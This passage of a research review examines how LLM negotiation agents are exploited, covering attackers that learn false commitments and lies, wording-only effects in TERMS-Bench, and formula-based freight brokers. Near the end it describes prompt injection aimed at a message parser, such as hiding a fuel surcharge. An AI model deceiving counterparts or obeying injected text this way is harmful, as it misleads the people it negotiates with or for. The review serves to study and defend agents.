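After costs, any deal leaves 40 units of profit to share, so an even split gives each side 20. An attacker that makes 65 leaves its target with a loss of 25, when the target could have refused and lost nothing. The result for GPT-5.2 is much less certain than the others, with an interval from about 25 to 53. (The table in the paper describes its intervals as applying to the increase in profit, but they fit the averages after the search.)

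The attackers learned to probe their targets, open with extreme demands and make false commitments. They could change their proposals as well as their messages, so the large gains don't show how much the messages contributed. Repeating the search with the attackers limited to intents would help separate the two effects.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained opponents by reinforcement learning instead of searching over prompts. They used three games, including one in which players have to exchange messages to divide coins well. GPT-OSS-120B, at low reasoning effort, was too cooperative, and the trained opponents exploited it. Piche and colleagues also trained an agent with a method that takes the other player's interests into account during learning, and an opponent trained against it failed to exploit it. This result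 is encouraging, but it covers only one way of training an opponent. The games also aren't zero-sum, so the opponent that earns the most may not be the one that does the most harm.

### Changing the words and keeping the offers

In all five experiments on wording described earlier, the offers could change along with the words. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that prevents this. The agent bargains over a price with a simulator. In each round, the simulator uses fixed formulas to decide whether to accept, leave or make an offer, and at what price. It then picks a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (conceding, holding or pressing). Finally, GPT-5.2 writes a message to match. The price reaches the agent separately, so the wording can't alter the offer.

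The simulator has six settings. Two of them, Candid and Taciturn, use the same formulas for offers and differ only in the cues that shape the messages. In Candid, the tone usually reflects the simulator's mood (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), which affects how it bargains. In Taciturn, every message has a neutral tone and a firm stance. Expressive and Strategic are a similar pair, but their formulas react more strongly to the agent's recent offers.

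All 13 models captured less of the available surplus when the messages were informative, although cues that an agent can ignore shouldn't reduce what it can earn. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically significant for nine models. Despite its large loss, Claude Opus 4.6 captured the most surplus overall, at 69.4%. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them play badly. In a version based on real Amazon products, the loss shrank for all 11 models tested, perhaps because the agents could rely on the product's usual price.

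This is better evidence that wording matters than the earlier experiments provide. The simulator chooses its offers by the same rules in both negotiations of a pair, although the offers can still drift apart because it responds to what the agent offers. However, the comparison is between averages over GPT-5.2's messages. To look for the worst case, researchers could replace GPT-5.2 with a model that searches for the most damaging words for each offer. The result would be a lower bound on $b_W$, since the simulator would still use a fixed bargaining strategy rather than the best one.

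### Turning attacks into intents

Researchers can also use a successful attack to improve the list of intents. If the attack works because of its content, they can add a new intent, such as "claim that a manager has approved the price". If it works only because of its wording, they can split an existing intent, such as into plain, polite and rhyming requests. They then teach the parser to recognise the new intents and the generator to write them. PSRO over prompts grows its list in a similar way, but it adds new instructions for the generator instead of messages an attacker has found.

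For the bicycle seller, adding the rhyme and the lie to the list of intents would raise $b_Z$ from 10 to 36 dollars. The seller would be as easy to exploit as before, but the analysis over intents would now include the weakness. This requires a generator that can reproduce the attack. If only one in five of its versions of the lie worked 90% of the time and the rest worked 10% of the time, the new intent would succeed in 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of games and save the buyer just 10.40 dollars. The analysis would still miss most of the weakness. Researchers should check that a new intent earns about as much as the attack it came from, and keep the original text as one of the generator's options if it doesn't.

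Researchers next train the seller again or solve the longer game, but the new agent may have weaknesses of its own. For example, it might reject the claim about the manager but accept one about an accountant. As in poker, the new strategy may even be easier to exploit than the old one, so researchers have to measure all three scores again.

Wang and colleagues turned the games in which attackers had succeeded into brief rules and added them to the target's prompt. Most of the earlier attacks then failed, and the targets did much better. Since the rules came from those attacks, training new attackers against the improved agents would be a more demanding test.

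A search may eventually stop finding anything, but that proves nothing about messages nobody has tried. Whatever rule testers use to decide when to stop, two sellers could respond identically to every message tested, even though one of them would give the bicycle away to anyone who mentions a certain lighthouse.

The amount of training an opponent needs to exploit an agent is still useful information, and Timbers and colleagues suggest judging agents partly by it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a related comparison for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version of the game, opponents trained to exploit an early Solly won about 1.0 unit per round, while the same kind of opponent won only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly had become harder for these opponents to exploit, although a stronger opponent might have won more.

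### Letting the decision-maker see only moves

Designers can avoid much of this testing by keeping the message text from the component that makes decisions, as He and colleagues did with their modular agent. They need to represent moves in a form that doesn't depend on reading text, and the component must use only that form.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) take the first step in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. In their simulator, buyers and sellers make binding offers by calling a function with a price, and accept or reject offers through another. Messages go through a separate function and are not binding, so a remark that $275 is too high can't count as an offer of $275, and a program can compute every payoff without interpreting text.

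Five models played 15,000 negotiations in this system, a third of them over products for which no price suited both sides. The models rarely agreed to deals that broke their own price limits. When some price suited both sides, every model did so in less than 1% of negotiations. When none did, buyers broke their limits at most 0.4% of the time, while the rate for sellers ranged from 0% for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1. The most successful model opened far above its costs and then conceded gradually, which earned it the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. The buyer that conceded most readily did worst on both measures.

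The structured offers made these results easy to measure, but a persuasive message could still affect the price because the models read each other's messages before choosing their next offer.

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, take the second step. Their program acts for a broker who hires trucking companies, called carriers, and wants to pay as little as possible. A formula chooses every offer, and a language model, if the broker uses one, only translates between numbers and sentences. In round $t$ of $T$, the broker offers

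$$\text{offer}(t) = r_{\min} + \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta} (r_{\text{target}} - r_{\min}), \qquad \beta = \frac{3}{s},$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest plausible rate, $r_{\text{target}}$ is the rate the broker hopes to settle for and $s$ is the difference between them as a percentage of $r_{\min}$. If the minimum is 2,000 dollars and the target is 2,020, then $s = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, and the broker has conceded 79% of the difference halfway through the negotiation. With a target of 2,150, it has conceded only 18%. The broker accepts the carrier's rate once it is no higher than its own next offer. If the target changes partway through, the program finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer and continues from there, or holds that offer if it is already above the new target. It therefore never withdraws an offer.

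Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, that set its own prices. Both faced the same simulated carriers, which followed fixed rules. Savings are 1 at the minimum rate and 0 at the maximum, and they cover only completed deals:

| | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Savings | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Offers withdrawn per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

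The difference in deals could be due to chance, but the difference in savings is statistically significant. If a failed negotiation counts as zero savings, the two have almost equal savings, at 0.444 and 0.447. When language models played the carriers, the formula closed 75.8% of deals, with savings of 0.707.

Flattery and threats don't affect the formula, but an opponent can still exploit it through the moves the opponent chooses. In these tests, the target was halfway between the minimum and maximum rates. If the target doesn't change, a carrier that knows the formula can demand that rate until the last round, when the broker will accept it. This would reduce the broker's savings to 0.5. Removing the effect of wording brings $b_M$ closer to $b_Z$ but doesn't make $b_Z$ small.

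### The parser as the weak point

Nguyen and colleagues describe their design as a structural defence against prompt injection, meaning text that tricks a language model into following an opponent's instructions. They note that the pricing engine "never processes carrier messages". But a parser still has to extract the carrier's rate from its message, and the opponent can target the parser instead. Suppose a carrier writes "I can do 2,050, plus 250 for fuel" and the parser records 2,050. The engine may correctly accept 2,050, and the broker is then billed 2,300. If the parser is itself a language model, the carrier could also write instructions aimed at it.

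The freight experiments hardly tested this, because the prompts told the language-model carriers to state rates in a set format and to signal clearly when they accepted or rejected an offer. Real carriers may write less clearly, and a dishonest one might be ambiguous on purpose. Combining the two designs would remove this weakness for prices. If carriers had to enter the full rate in a binding field, and the engine read only that field, a fuel charge mentioned in a message would not be binding.

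This protection also makes the engine ignore useful information. A carrier might mention that its truck is nearby and empty, which suggests that it would accept a low rate, but the formula would still raise its offer on schedule. The comparison with GPT-OSS 20B doesn't show how much such details would help, because its carriers followed fixed rules and had none to reveal. Designers can add fields for details they expect to matter, such as pickup times or payment terms, but they can't anticipate everything a carrier might mention.

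A compromise would be to let a language model read the messages and adjust the formula's offer by up to, say, 20 dollars in either direction. The model could then offer less to the carrier with the empty truck, but no message could raise the broker's offer more than 20 dollars above the formula's figure for that round.
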